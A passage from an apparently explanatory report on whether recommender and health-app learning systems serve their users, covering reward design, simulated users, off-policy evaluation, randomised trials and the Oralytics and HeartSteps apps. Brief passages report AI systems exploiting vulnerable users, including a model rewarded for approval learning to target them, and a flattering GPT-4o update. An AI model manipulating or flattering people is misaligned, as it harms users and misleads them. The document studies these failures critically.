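5. A language model used the whole conversation to label new examples as respectful or not, which gives a reward of 1 or 0.

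The conversation took about 16 minutes on average. People meant very different things by respect. They used 12 features between them, such as staying in one's own orchard or collecting rubbish before eating apples, and only one pair of participants relied on the same set. The personal reward models agreed with their owners' later judgements 68% of the time, or 59% without the reflection in the middle steps, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A single neural network trained on everyone's labels scored 48%, so averaging people's views did not capture what individuals meant by respect.

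The advantage disappeared in a second study, in which nine people judged what a self-driving car should do in unavoidable accidents. Conversation again beat the version without reflection, by 65% to 53%. But simple neural networks trained on 30 labels per person did better than both, scoring 79% with a separate network for each person and 77% with one shared network. These participants agreed with one another more, and a shared model lost little by ignoring their differences. Personal rewards therefore seem most useful where people disagree and will answer only a few questions.

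Blair and colleagues built rewards but didn't train any system to pursue them. A reward model that is wrong in about a third of cases could be a poor target for a strong optimiser, which would tend to find its mistakes. Participants also said that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. That may be the informed thought that reflective endorsement requires, but a chatbot run by a company could just as easily suggest definitions that suit the company.

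A user's definition of a reward can also go out of date. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that the usual models of human feedback, which treat people as rational apart from random mistakes, ignore personality, setting and changes over time, such as changes in energy and motivation. A user who defines a reward late at night might well regret it the next morning.

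### How far ahead a user must plan

People can also try to train a system through what they choose to watch. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how much foresight this takes. In its model, which builds on Kleinberg and colleagues' two selves, a deliberate self decides whether to start an item and an impulsive self decides how long to stay. The platform is designed to keep users engaged for as long as possible, and it infers what kind of user someone is from what they agree to start.

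One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose that a calm track is worth 10 to this listener and one of the singer's songs is worth 8, but that the singer holds them for longer. The app therefore offers the singer. The listener can accept, or can refuse and get nothing for now. Suppose that one refusal is enough to make the app switch to calm music for good. If γ is now the listener's own discount factor, the two totals are:

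Accept: 8 + 8γ + 8γ² + … = 8/(1 − γ)

Refuse: 0 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10γ/(1 − γ)

Refusing is better if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which here must be longer than five tracks. In general, it must be longer than:

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

Here r(b) is the value of the better item and r(a) is the value of the tempting one. If the singer's songs were worth 9, the listener would have to look ten tracks ahead, because the gain from each later track would be smaller. A listener who looks fewer than ten tracks ahead accepts every song, and the app keeps optimising for its own objective.

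The threshold applies when the app's predictions mostly reflect people who prefer the tempting content. If enough users wanted calm music, the app would offer it from the start and nobody would have to refuse anything. How easily one person can steer the system therefore depends partly on what other people do.

A button can help, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose each press lowers the listener's payoff by 1, and the singer keeps them listening twice as long as calm music does. In Shirali's solution, the listener can then signal with the button and still accept the singer's first song about half the time. That first step gives the listener a payoff of 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 instead of zero, and the required horizon falls from 5 tracks to 3.5.

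This assumes that the app responds to the signal. If each plain refusal had only a one in ten chance of switching the app to calm music, the same calculation would give a horizon of 41 tracks instead of 5. Mozilla's 11% for "Not interested" measures something different, but it suggests that a weak response is realistic. Shirali's users also know exactly what each item is worth to them, and the platform knows their strategy. Real users have to learn both by trial and error, so their task is probably harder.

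### Who is responsible for the feed

A company that offers controls may claim that users are now responsible for what they see. The claim has some merit. Someone who picks a chronological feed and finds it dull is still seeing what they chose, and a company that honours such choices deserves credit.

But the claim fails in Shirali's model, even though the model assumes that users understand the system and that it responds to them perfectly. Users who don't plan far enough ahead still get the feed that suits the platform. They have to plan only because the company rewards the system for the time users spend instead of the value they get. Shirali notes that a platform could reduce this burden by changing that objective, which users cannot do.

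Responsibility for what users see should depend on what a control demonstrably does and how much effort it takes. A viewer who pressed "Not interested" in 2022 and kept getting similar videos had done what YouTube asked. Social Media Today's *Instagram rolls out algorithm control option to all English speaking users* predicts that most people won't use Instagram's new tool at all, as has happened with other privacy and security settings. This is a commentator's opinion without figures, but if it is right, the company's choice of default settings will determine what most people see.

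### Children and people with compulsive habits

Consent and user controls assume an adult who can weigh a choice and stick to it. Greene and colleagues warn that a system rewarded for engagement may learn to concentrate on the young, the elderly and the distracted. They also cite a study of young adults in which TikTok users with less self-control were more prone to addictive viewing.

Research on children normally requires a parent's permission and, where the child is old enough, the child's own agreement. A parent can read a platform's terms but can't keep track of 200 recommendations a day. Children's tastes are also still forming, so there are fewer settled preferences to compare a shift against, and a young child may be unable to give up one enjoyable video for the sake of the next five. The company therefore has to take more responsibility for protecting children. It could explore only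 within a vetted catalogue, leave viewing time out of the reward and make the protective settings the default. Meta offers under-18s some extra controls that they can choose, but a control that a child has to find and switch on leaves the child responsible for their own protection.

Shirali's model assumes that a person's deliberate self decides whether to begin using the system, and compulsive habits undermine that assumption. Someone who can't make that decision never refuses, so the system can't distinguish them from an enthusiast. Adding more controls won't help if the person can't bring themselves to use them when it matters.

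Users may benefit from limits that they set in a calmer moment and cannot easily reverse. A system could apply a request for stricter limits at once but wait a day before loosening them. Someone who scrolls at midnight could then set a curfew in the morning and be unable to cancel it that night. Requests that expire instead loosen the limits by default. On Threads, where requests last at most a week, someone avoiding betting posts would have to renew theirs 52 times a year, sometimes on days when they wanted to bet.

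A company could offer usage limits to everyone instead of trying to detect who needs them. Detection would require a list of the users who find it hardest to stop, and in experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model rewarded for approval learned to identify such users and exploit them.

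## Testing whether a system serves its users

Training is meant to raise the reward, so a rising reward shows only that training works. In a music app, the reward could rise because the songs are better or because listeners find it hard to stop listening.

A test of benefit therefore needs an outcome that the system was not trained on, such as how people feel about their week's listening or how long they slept. The company also must not have used that outcome to choose between versions, because selection works like training. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and a team keeps the one that scores best on a well-being survey. By luck alone, the winner's score will average about 1.9 standard errors above its true value, which is nearly enough to look like a real improvement. Measuring the winner again on new users removes this bias. Teams can also reserve a few outcomes for occasional audits,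 so that years of launch decisions don't make them unreliable as tests.

A careful team starts with tests that expose nobody to the new policy and works towards real users.

### Simulated users

*RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that Google released for simulating users. A user model gives each simulated person traits, some of which the recommender can't observe, such as satisfaction. A document model generates the items to recommend. The recommender offers a list, a choice model determines which item the person picks, and a transition rule updates the person's traits. The recommender then receives the person's response and offers its next list.

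In one of the tool's example worlds, items range from "chocolate", which holds attention but lowers satisfaction over time, to "kale", which does the opposite. RecSim's *Developing an Environment* (2019), a tutorial, gives the rules:

exposureₜ₊₁ = β × exposureₜ + 2(k − ½) + noise

satisfaction = σ(τ × exposure)

Here k runs from 0 for pure chocolate to 1 for pure kale, β sets how slowly the effect of past items fades, and τ (tau) is the person's sensitivity. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Viewing time rises with satisfaction and is longer for chocolate.

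To see how much depends on these rules, suppose that β is 0.9, that there is no noise, and that viewing time is 10 minutes times satisfaction for a chocolate item and 5 minutes times satisfaction for a kale item. On a diet of pure kale, exposure settles at 10, and on pure chocolate at −10. The long-run results are:

| Sensitivity (τ) | Satisfaction on chocolate | Satisfaction on kale | Minutes per chocolate item | Minutes per kale item |
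|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

A system limited to one diet and built to maximise viewing time would serve kale to the first population and chocolate to the second. Whether long-term engagement and satisfaction go together therefore depends on a number the designer set.

Errors in the rules are also easy to miss. The code in one public copy of the tutorial reverses the sign in the exposure formula, so items labelled as kale make people less satisfied. It also swaps the viewing times, so these items hold attention for longer, and the two labels have in effect changed places. But the choice rule still favours items labelled as chocolate, which means simulated people prefer to click on whatever is good for them. The program still runs, and its output gives no sign that the clicks no longer fit the rest of the example.

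Ie and colleagues want their simulator to provide controlled settings that each reproduce one aspect of user behaviour, and they do not expect anyone to deploy a policy learned in it. This is a sensible use, because an engineer can train a system on simulated users who choose in one way and test it on users who choose in another. In one study they describe, a method that planned ahead still beat short-sighted ones after such a switch. This finding about the method holds whether or not real people resemble either group.

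*RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), a successor to RecSim, can estimate the parameters of its simulated users from data, including hidden ones like satisfaction. This is better than guessing τ, but a model fitted only to behaviour still can't distinguish a contented viewer from a compulsive one. The learned user models that predict preference shifts have the same weakness.

Simulations are more convincing when they find a problem than when they don't. If a policy exploits simulated users under assumptions the team finds plausible, the team has a reason to redesign it before release. If the policy passes, the result applies only to users who behave as its designers assumed, so the team should at least vary τ and report the values at which the result changes.

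### Language models as test users

Many recent simulators use language models instead of hand-written rules to play the users. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) give each of 1,000 simulated people a personality and a daily schedule, with places, moods and budgets that give them reasons to open an app. The results seem lifelike, although another language model judged how human they seemed.

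Predicting what a particular person does next is harder. In *AlignUSER* (2026), general-purpose models that had only been told whom to imitate matched the person's next action 8% to 22% of the time, and a model trained for the task matched it 51% to 53% of the time. The researchers also compared their simulator with 55 past live tests on a food recommendation platform, measuring the number of pages people visited. Reproducing those tests perfectly would show that the simulator predicts browsing well, but not whether the platform benefits its users.

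The general-purpose models in that comparison are now old, but newer ones may not solve the problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks and found that more capable models were not necessarily more faithful. The simulated users also gave uniformly more positive feedback than the real ones. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) cites similar evidence that simulated users accept most film suggestions, while real users reject nearly half. In a safety test, this bias makes poor systems look acceptable.

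A trait written into a simulated user can determine the result of a test. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed the description of simulated film viewers from not very active to highly active without changing their tastes. In one simulator, average satisfaction rose from 3.18 to 7.44. When the researchers filled nine tenths of the list with films that suited the viewers badly, the active viewers' average was still 6.51, about twice the inactive viewers' average for a much better list. Among real users of the same film site, more active people gave lower ratings. The researchers propose giving each simulated user a standard based on the real person's history and letting them leave when a page falls below it.

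In a paper from Spotify, *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) work out when a trial on language models could replace one on people. Experimenters first use past trials in which both humans and models responded to learn how to translate a model's response into a human one. For the translation to be valid in a new trial, the model's response and the user's traits must together capture everything about how the tested change affects people, and the relationship between model and human responses must be the same as in the past trials.

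In an archive of past tests by the website Upworthy, the language models' raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect on humans, and the translation closed the gap. But nobody can confirm the second condition for a really new design without asking humans. Persson and colleagues conclude that trials on people are correct by design, while trials on language models are correct "only by assumption". They add that long-term outcomes make the problem harder, and these outcomes matter most for a system that may change its users.

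*PsyBer-Agent* (2026) simulates users with explicit states for thought, emotion and self-image. The paper acknowledges that if its psychological assumptions are wrong, aligning the simulated users with them may reinforce the error.

### Estimates from stored records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from records made under an old one. It uses the reactions of real people but doesn't expose anyone to the new policy. When each record contains one choice, the estimate is:

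V = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / n

Here rᵢ is the outcome in record i, and the weight wᵢ is the new policy's probability of making the recorded choice divided by the old policy's probability. The outcome can be anything in the records, so a team can use survey answers even if it trained the system on clicks.

For example, suppose that an old policy shows item A 80% of the time and item B 20% of the time, and that a new policy reverses this. Of 1,000 records, 800 are of people who saw A, 400 of whom were satisfied, and 200 are of people who saw B, 140 of whom were satisfied. Each A record has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each B record a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The estimate for the new policy is:

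(0.25 × 400 + 4 × 140) / 1,000 = 0.66

The old policy satisfied 54% of people, so the new one looks better. But the weighting makes the estimate for the new policy less certain, because most of it comes from 200 records that each count four times. The 95% interval is about 58% to 74%. A live trial could be as precise with about 120 people on the new policy.

The method also requires that the old policy gave every relevant choice some chance, since no weight can make up for an item that nobody saw. The records must also contain whatever the old policy based its choices on. If editors had chosen the 200 people for item B because they expected them to like it, the 70% satisfaction rate would not apply to everyone else. According to Google Research's post introducing the simulator *RecSim*, many of the factors behind users' choices are missing from such data.

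Long-run effects are much harder to estimate, because the weights for successive choices multiply. A person who received B ten times in a row has a weight of 4¹⁰, or about a million. The new policy would give this history to about 11% of users, but the old one gives it to about one in ten million. A company with a million stored histories would probably have none like it, so the estimate would leave out what happens to that 11%. If one did turn up, that person's reaction would outweigh all the others.

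Engineers can cap the weights, which steadies the estimate by giving less influence to the histories that most resemble the new policy. They can also predict the missing reactions with a model of users, but the test then relies on simulation again. Ie and colleagues point out that the problem is especially likely when a company moves from immediate to long-term rewards, because a system built for immediate rewards rarely acts as one built for long-term rewards would.

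A third option is to look for early signs of an outcome that takes time to appear. Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, do this for return visits, which they describe as sparse and only weakly connected to any single recommendation. But return visits are a form of engagement and only a proxy for whether the system serves its users, so early signs of them are even less direct evidence.

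### Trials on real users

A randomised trial assigns people to the old or new policy by chance. With enough people, the groups start out similar, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference can be attributed to the policy. The policy's effects may take months to appear, in which case a two-week trial would miss most of them. Ie and colleagues cite evidence that the quality and number of advertisements change how people respond to advertising over months, and that more varied recommendations on YouTube had similarly slow effects.

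Companies can keep a holdout group, a small random share of users who stay on the old policy long after everyone else has moved to the new one. If the group skips a whole year of launches, comparing it with other users also shows the combined effect of many changes that were each too small to detect. One of the two groups gets the worse system for that year, but without the holdout the company would not learn which system is worse.

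Well-being surveys should go to random samples of both groups at the same time, and to people who have stopped using the service. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and a new policy makes nobody happier but drives away 100 of the dissatisfied. A survey of the remaining 900 would show satisfaction rising from 60% to 67%.

These surveys also need to be large. Changes to feeds shift attitudes by about 0.03 standard deviations, and a trial needs roughly 17,000 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

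Average well-being can rise even when some users are seriously harmed. If 95% of users gain 0.1 points on a ten-point scale and the other 5% lose a whole point, the average still rises by 0.045. A team can't observe the effect on any one person, because each person is in only one group of the trial, but it can check whether very low scores are more common under the new policy. It can also look separately at people who seemed vulnerable before the trial, such as those who already used the app heavily at night. The team should name these subgroups in advance. If it looks at 20 of them afterwards, on average one will show a "significant" effect by chance, and a team that wants to launch can then dismiss a real harm as chance too.

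### A sleep reminder that increased night use

A trial on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users shows why teams should measure what they care about, and for longer than seems necessary. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses the trial, which tested a campaign meant to get people to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, until each had received one clip. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

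During the campaign, the group with the boosted clips used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall than the control group. Only 18.5% of the boosted group received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the control group. The implied increase in night use was 93% for those who received one because of the boost. Eight weeks later, the whole boosted group's night use was still 3.6% higher than the control group's, but the effect on total use had faded.

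Luo and colleagues think the clips acted as exploration. The system had underestimated some people's interest in celebrities, corrected its estimate from their reactions, and kept recommending related content after the campaign ended. Games, anime and sport gained a larger share of recommendations, and the categories that had most often appeared alongside celebrity videos generally gained the most. Live-stream viewing, which the feed's ranking doesn't control, did not change.

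The increase looks solid. The published margins of error are too narrow because they treat one person's eight days as eight separate observations, but the effects would still be distinguishable from zero with margins nearly three times as wide. The explanation is less certain. Celebrity videos rose from 2.03% of recommendations to about 2.06%, which seems a very small change to keep so many people awake. The researchers report that the change was largest among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but those differences could be due to chance. People watched a larger share of what they were offered in almost every category. This may mean that the recommendations matched their interests better, as the researchers argue, or that they became more attached to the app, which the researchers can't rule out.

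The trial showed that the campaign failed at its stated aim, although a team that counted only how many people watched a reminder would have called the campaign a success. The trial did not measure sleep or regret, so it can't show how much worse off people were, if at all.

### When the control group learns too

A system that keeps learning during a trial also makes the two groups harder to compare. They usually share parts of one model, which trains on everyone's reactions. If people in the test group respond well to celebrity videos, the model may start to recommend those videos to the control group. If the full effect of a policy is a 10% rise in night use, but the shared model also raises night use in the control group by 3%, the trial will show a difference of about 7%.

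Luo and colleagues expect this leakage to have been small, because only a tenth of users were in the test group and the campaign changed about one in 400 of their daily recommendations. They treat their results as lower bounds. But leakage can also exaggerate an effect. If live-streamers spend more time on viewers in the test group, they have less for the control group, so the difference between the groups overstates the effect.

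The cleanest solution is to run two copies of the learner, each trained only on its own group. This is expensive, and a copy that learns from 1% of users may have too little data to find a harmful strategy that the full system would learn after launch. Starting the test copy from a fully trained policy reduces that problem.

Outside researchers have less control over such tests. Greene and colleagues warn that platforms that automatically experiment on their users may unknowingly interfere with other people's field experiments. For example, if a researcher hides angry posts from a user and the user then clicks on different things, the platform's algorithm may learn from those clicks and change the posts it sends.

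### Six months of altered feeds

The trial reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested five ways of ranking feeds on consenting Americans who used Facebook, Reddit and X, and measured several outcomes. Some rankings promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Others added reliable news, favoured posts that supporters of both parties would value, or inserted posts that contradicted political stereotypes.

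Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The study found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the rankings that added news and challenged stereotypes. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations without significantly worsening participants' experiences, so on this evidence it is the most attractive of the five. Adding news reduced polarisation by 0.044, so a team that measured only polarisation would have rated it just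 as highly.

These effects are small, and only three of the ten main outcomes that the researchers registered in advance changed significantly. One of these, the fall in polarisation, was only just significant when the rankings were pooled, so it would be good to see it repeated. Responses fell from 5,700 in the survey before the election to 3,739 in the final one, though people left the different groups at similar rates. The trial could change feeds only on desktop computers, while most people scroll on their phones, so the effects were probably smaller than they would be if a platform adopted the rankings itself.

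### Sandboxes and outside access

Trials like this one use a browser extension to reorder each batch of posts before the user sees it. Piccardi and colleagues also used their extension to place short survey questions in the feed as if they were posts, so that people could answer while they scrolled.

Researchers can use this method without the platform's permission, but it reaches only the last step of the process. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide for researchers, notes that they have less and less access to the full set of posts a platform could have shown someone. They can reorder the 30 to 50 posts that arrive but can't recover the ones the platform left out. They also can't change the reward, lengthen the planning horizon or see which users the system has learned to treat differently. An extension can therefore show that a different feed would be better, but not what the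 platform's own learner is doing.

In a sandbox, consenting volunteers would use the real service with a separate copy of its learner, and researchers could vary the reward or the discount factor and watch what the system learns to do. For the results to be independent, outsiders would have to choose which outcomes to measure, run the surveys and be free to publish.

Volunteers are not typical users. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 62% of volunteers were Democrats or leaned Democratic. People who struggle to control their use may be less likely to sign up, or may sign up because they want help. A sandbox is therefore more useful for discovering that a kind of harm can happen than for estimating how common it is. The larger obstacle is that the company decides whether a sandbox exists and who may enter it, unless the law requires otherwise. The company has little to gain from a sandbox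 where researchers might find harm.

### A plan that can stop a launch

A team can decide in advance which results would stop a launch, before it has a favourite version or a date to meet. For a feed that is about to start planning a week ahead, the plan might look like this:

| Test | What the team measures | Result that stops the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Satisfaction of simulated users, over every sensitivity the team finds plausible | Lower than under the old policy at any of them |
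| Stored records | Estimated share of "worth my time" answers | Lower than the old policy's share |
| Sandbox with 2,000 adults for eight weeks | Share who tried to cut down and failed | More than 5 percentage points above the comparison group |
| Live trial for three months, with separate learners | Share who call their week's use time well spent | The trial can't rule out a fall of 2 points overall, or of 3 points among people who were already heavy night users |
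| Holdout of 1% of users for a year after launch | The same share, and use between 1 and 5 a.m. | The same limits, or a rise of 5% in night use; the company then restores the old policy |

The thresholds are examples, and a team would have to defend its own. The wording of the live trial's pass rule matters more than the numbers. Companies often launch when a trial finds no significant harm, but a trial that is too small will rarely find any. Under this plan, an inconclusive result stops the launch, which gives the team a reason to collect enough data. If about 60% of people normally call their time well spent, the team needs about 9,400 answers from each group to give a harmless policy an 80% chance of passing the overall limit. It needs about another 4,200 from the heavy night users in each group for the limit that applies to them.

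Someone who gains nothing from the launch should keep the test plan and have the authority to enforce it, as independent monitors do in some medical trials. Expert testers had doubts about OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, while users rated it favourably. A rule written beforehand would have settled how much those doubts should count against the ratings.

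## Health apps as a complete design example

Unlike the designers of a feed, designers of a health app often start with a goal they share with their users. Oralytics is an app for people at risk of dental disease. Dentists recommend brushing for two minutes twice a day, but many people forget or give up. Messages can remind them, though someone who gets too many may stop reading them, so Oralytics uses reinforcement learning to decide when to send one. Its developers, mainly at Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), have published its reward formula, its code and a list of its breakdowns, so outsiders can follow the design from purpose to result.

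### What the system observes and controls

Each participant receives an electric toothbrush that records how long they brush and how long they press too hard. Twice a day, an hour before the person's usual brushing time, the system decides whether to send a message. The decision depends on whether it is morning or evening, how well the person has brushed and how often they have received messages over the past week, and whether they opened the app the day before.

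A program separate from the learning algorithm chooses what each message says. According to Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, this program picks at random among three kinds of message: one about winning a gift, one about winning a gift for a favourite charity, and one with questions or feedback about brushing. The learning algorithm therefore can't find out which appeals work best on which people.

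Oralytics also doesn't learn to plan ahead. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, accept that today's message can affect how someone responds tomorrow, which would normally be a reason to use full reinforcement learning. But each person takes part for only 70 days, which yields 140 noisy observations, too few to learn such effects reliably. The team therefore chose a bandit and wrote one later effect, fatigue, into the reward by hand. Training doesn't reward the system for slowly changing its users, but fatigue, which the designers anticipated, is the only long-term harm it accounts for.

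### A cost for wearing people out

The reward comes from Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*. Brushing quality, Q, is the number of seconds a person brushes (B) minus the seconds of excessive pressure (P), up to a maximum of 180:

Q = min(B − P, 180)

The maximum stops the system from encouraging people to brush for too long. Q is still a proxy. It ignores whether people clean every part of the mouth, because the toothbrush recorded this in only about 82% of sessions in a pilot study. The reward, R, is brushing quality minus a cost, C:

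R = Q − C

The cost is zero if the system sends nothing. If it sends a message, the cost is the sum of two charges:

- ξ₁ (xi), if the person's recent brushing quality averages more than 111 seconds and they received messages at more than half of recent opportunities
- ξ₂, if they received messages at more than 80% of recent opportunities, however well they brush

Both averages cover the past week and give more weight to recent sessions. In 2022 the team planned to set each charge at 100, subject to further data.

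For example, suppose that two people have both averaged 120 seconds over the past week. Each will probably score 110 tonight without a message and 125 with one. The first received messages at 40% of recent opportunities and the second at 60%. The expected rewards are:

| | First person (40%) | Second person (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Send a message | 125 − 0 = 125 | 125 − 100 = 25 |
| Send nothing | 110 | 110 |

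The message would add 15 seconds of brushing tonight in both cases, but only the first person should get it. For the second, any penalty above 15 would be enough to withhold it. Someone who brushes this well and received messages at more than 80% of opportunities would incur both penalties. These total 200, more than the highest possible score, so together they work like a limit, since no improvement in brushing could justify another message.

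The real system subtracts a penalty for each message from past rewards and fits a linear formula to the results, so it learns only roughly when the penalty is too high to justify sending a message.

In setting the cost, the team also didn't treat annoyance as a harm in itself. It judged its designs by brushing quality alone, and included the cost because it expected people who tire of messages to respond less to later ones. If a message irritated someone for weeks without affecting their brushing, the team would have no reason, by that measure, to increase the cost.

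### Comparing designs on simulated users

Researchers can't easily change an algorithm once a clinical trial has begun, so the team had to settle most questions beforehand. Its guidelines, *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), adapt a data science framework with three requirements: predictability, computability and stability. For an app like this, predictability means the algorithm is likely to choose well for its users, computability means it can run on time with the data it will have, and stability means it still does well when the designers' assumptions change.

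To compare possible penalties for sending messages, the team built simulated users from the brushing records of 13 people in an earlier study. That study had sent no messages, so the researchers had to assume how people would respond to them. They assumed that a message never makes the next brushing worse, but that too many messages make later ones less effective. Depending on the version of the simulation, too many messages reduced the effect of later ones to 80% of its previous size, to 50% or to zero. If the system then sent fewer messages, the user recovered after a week.

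Each simulated trial had 72 users, and the team ran 100 trials for every combination of penalties. It compared average brushing and the brushing of the user at the 25th percentile. The second measure guards against a design that helps most people at the expense of the worst brushers. Having no penalty gave the worst results on both measures in every version. The best penalties varied, and the team chose intermediate values.

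The simulation is weaker support for the penalty than it seems, because its rule for when users tire of messages used the same thresholds as the penalty. It could show how large the penalty should be if people tire in that way, but not whether they do.

### Keeping every choice possible

Oralytics estimates how much a message would help and how uncertain that estimate is. The probability of sending the message rises with the estimated chance of a benefit, but fixed limits keep it away from 0 and 1, so a message is never certain or impossible. In the 2022 simulations, the limits were 0.1 and 0.9. According to *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024), a related app for young adults who use cannabis kept the probability between 0.2 and 0.8.

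With two decisions a day, limits of 0.2 and 0.8 on the probability of sending a message mean that each person can expect about 3 to 11 messages a week. The limits also help researchers afterwards, because if no choice had a probability below 0.2, no record would get a weight above five in off-policy evaluation of a single decision. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), which describes an app that encourages walking, gives another reason for the limits, which is that they keep the algorithm exploring so that it can't get locked into one policy.

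The drawback is that the system must sometimes choose the action it estimates to be worse. With a lower limit of 0.2, the second person in the example would still get the unwanted message one time in five.

### Monitoring and fallback

Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, sort problems by severity:

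| Level | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Damages people's experience or the research data | Someone receives far too many messages |
| Yellow | Stops the algorithm from learning or choosing properly | Toothbrush data don't arrive |
| Green | Needs recording so that later analysis is valid | Nobody has documented a repair |

Software emailed the engineers when it detected a fault, and staff checked each day how many messages every participant was due to receive. The team also decided in advance what should happen when something broke:

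1. Every morning the system drew up a schedule of messages for the rest of each person's 70 days. If a phone couldn't get a new schedule, it used the last one it had received.
2. If the system couldn't draw up a schedule, it gave each message a probability of 0.5.
3. If new data were missing or malformed, the system stored what it had but didn't learn from it.

The trial needed all three rules. The learning system went down for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 people, and for two days in January 2024, affecting 24. Their phones kept using the stored schedules. Early in the trial, staff noticed that few participants had any messages scheduled. Another program had stopped waiting before all the schedules were ready and had sent some people blank ones. Engineers fixed the problem the next business day.

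Neither Oralytics nor MiWaves detected an unreasonable number of messages or a probability outside the limits. But an engineering error in Oralytics ruined the data of seven participants, about 9% of the total, and one purpose of the red category is to protect research data.

The monitoring mainly detects broken software. Trella and colleagues define a failure of learning as a technical fault, such as malformed data, and exclude problems such as a bad starting point or a change in the population. A policy that worked as programmed but learned something harmful would trigger an alarm only if it sent too many or too few messages. That may be enough for an app that only decides whether to send a reminder, but a feed that chooses among millions of videos could do a lot of harm without showing an unusual number of them.

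### What the trial found

The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 adults from UCLA dental clinics. Everyone used Oralytics, so there was no comparison group without it. But because chance partly determined whether someone received a message, researchers can compare how people brushed after receiving one with how they brushed after receiving none. This comparison is the trial's main planned analysis. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; final version published April 2025) leaves it to separate work and examines whether the algorithm learned anything. The 2026 paper is about monitoring. Neither paper shows that the messages improved brushing.

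Using the 72 participants with usable data, the researchers looked at what the algorithm had come to believe about messages in 16 situations. They then reran the trial 500 times on simulated participants for whom a message made no difference in the situation they were testing. In three of the situations they highlight, the results were:

- **Evening, poor brushing, few recent messages, app not opened the day before:** the algorithm learned that a message helps, and chance is an unlikely explanation.
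- **Morning, nearly ideal brushing, more recent messages, app opened:** it learned that a message doesn't help, and chance is again unlikely.
- **Morning, poor brushing, more recent messages, app not opened:** it seemed to learn that a message helps, but the reruns often showed the same pattern.

Without the reruns, the third result would have looked like a success.

Oralytics learned one policy from everyone's data and personalised by applying it to different circumstances. The team had expected this to work better than learning a separate policy for each person from only 140 decisions. When it simulated both designs after the trial, average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with the shared policy and 69.4 with separate ones. The researchers conclude that sharing was worthwhile, but a gain of 0.3 seconds hardly matters for dental health. The team planned to start the second phase of Oralytics,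 a randomised controlled trial, in spring 2025.

### Could the personalisation be chance?

In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) developed the rerun method for HeartSteps. The 91 people in that trial had mildly raised blood pressure. Five times a day, the app decided whether to suggest physical activity, and its reward depended on the number of steps the person took in the next 30 minutes. It could not send a suggestion when the phone's sensors indicated that the person might be driving. Unlike Oralytics, it learned separately for each person.

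After the trial, the algorithm's estimates for some people looked like clear evidence of personalisation. For one person, it predicted almost from the start that suggestions would help every time. But the algorithm picks actions partly at random and learns from the results, so a few lucky outcomes early on can influence both its later choices and its later estimates. To find out whether this could explain the patterns, the researchers took four steps:

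1. They defined a pattern that would suggest personalisation. For example, a person counted as "interesting" if the algorithm predicted a benefit from suggestions at least 90% of the time, or at most 10% of the time.
2. They fitted a model to each person's records and removed the effect they were testing. In this case, suggestions no longer changed the number of steps.
3. They reran the algorithm 500 times on each simulated person, with new random choices each time. Most of the person's circumstances, and the ups and downs in steps that the model couldn't explain, stayed as they were in the real trial.
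4. They counted how often the reruns produced a pattern at least as strong as the real one.

Of the 63 people with enough data, 18 were interesting by this definition. Suggestions had no effect on anyone in the reruns, yet in about a fifth of them at least 18 people still met the definition. An app can therefore appear to have learned what works for more than a quarter of its users when none of its suggestions work.

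The result changed when the researchers separated positive from negative predictions. For 17 of the 18 people, the algorithm had consistently predicted a benefit, more than in any rerun. Only one person had consistently negative predictions, fewer than in any rerun. This suggests that the algorithm had learned that suggestions helped many people. But "always send" is a simple rule, and learning it for someone doesn't show that the app can pick the right moments.

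Better evidence of that comes from a second test, which asked whether the algorithm predicted different benefits in different circumstances:

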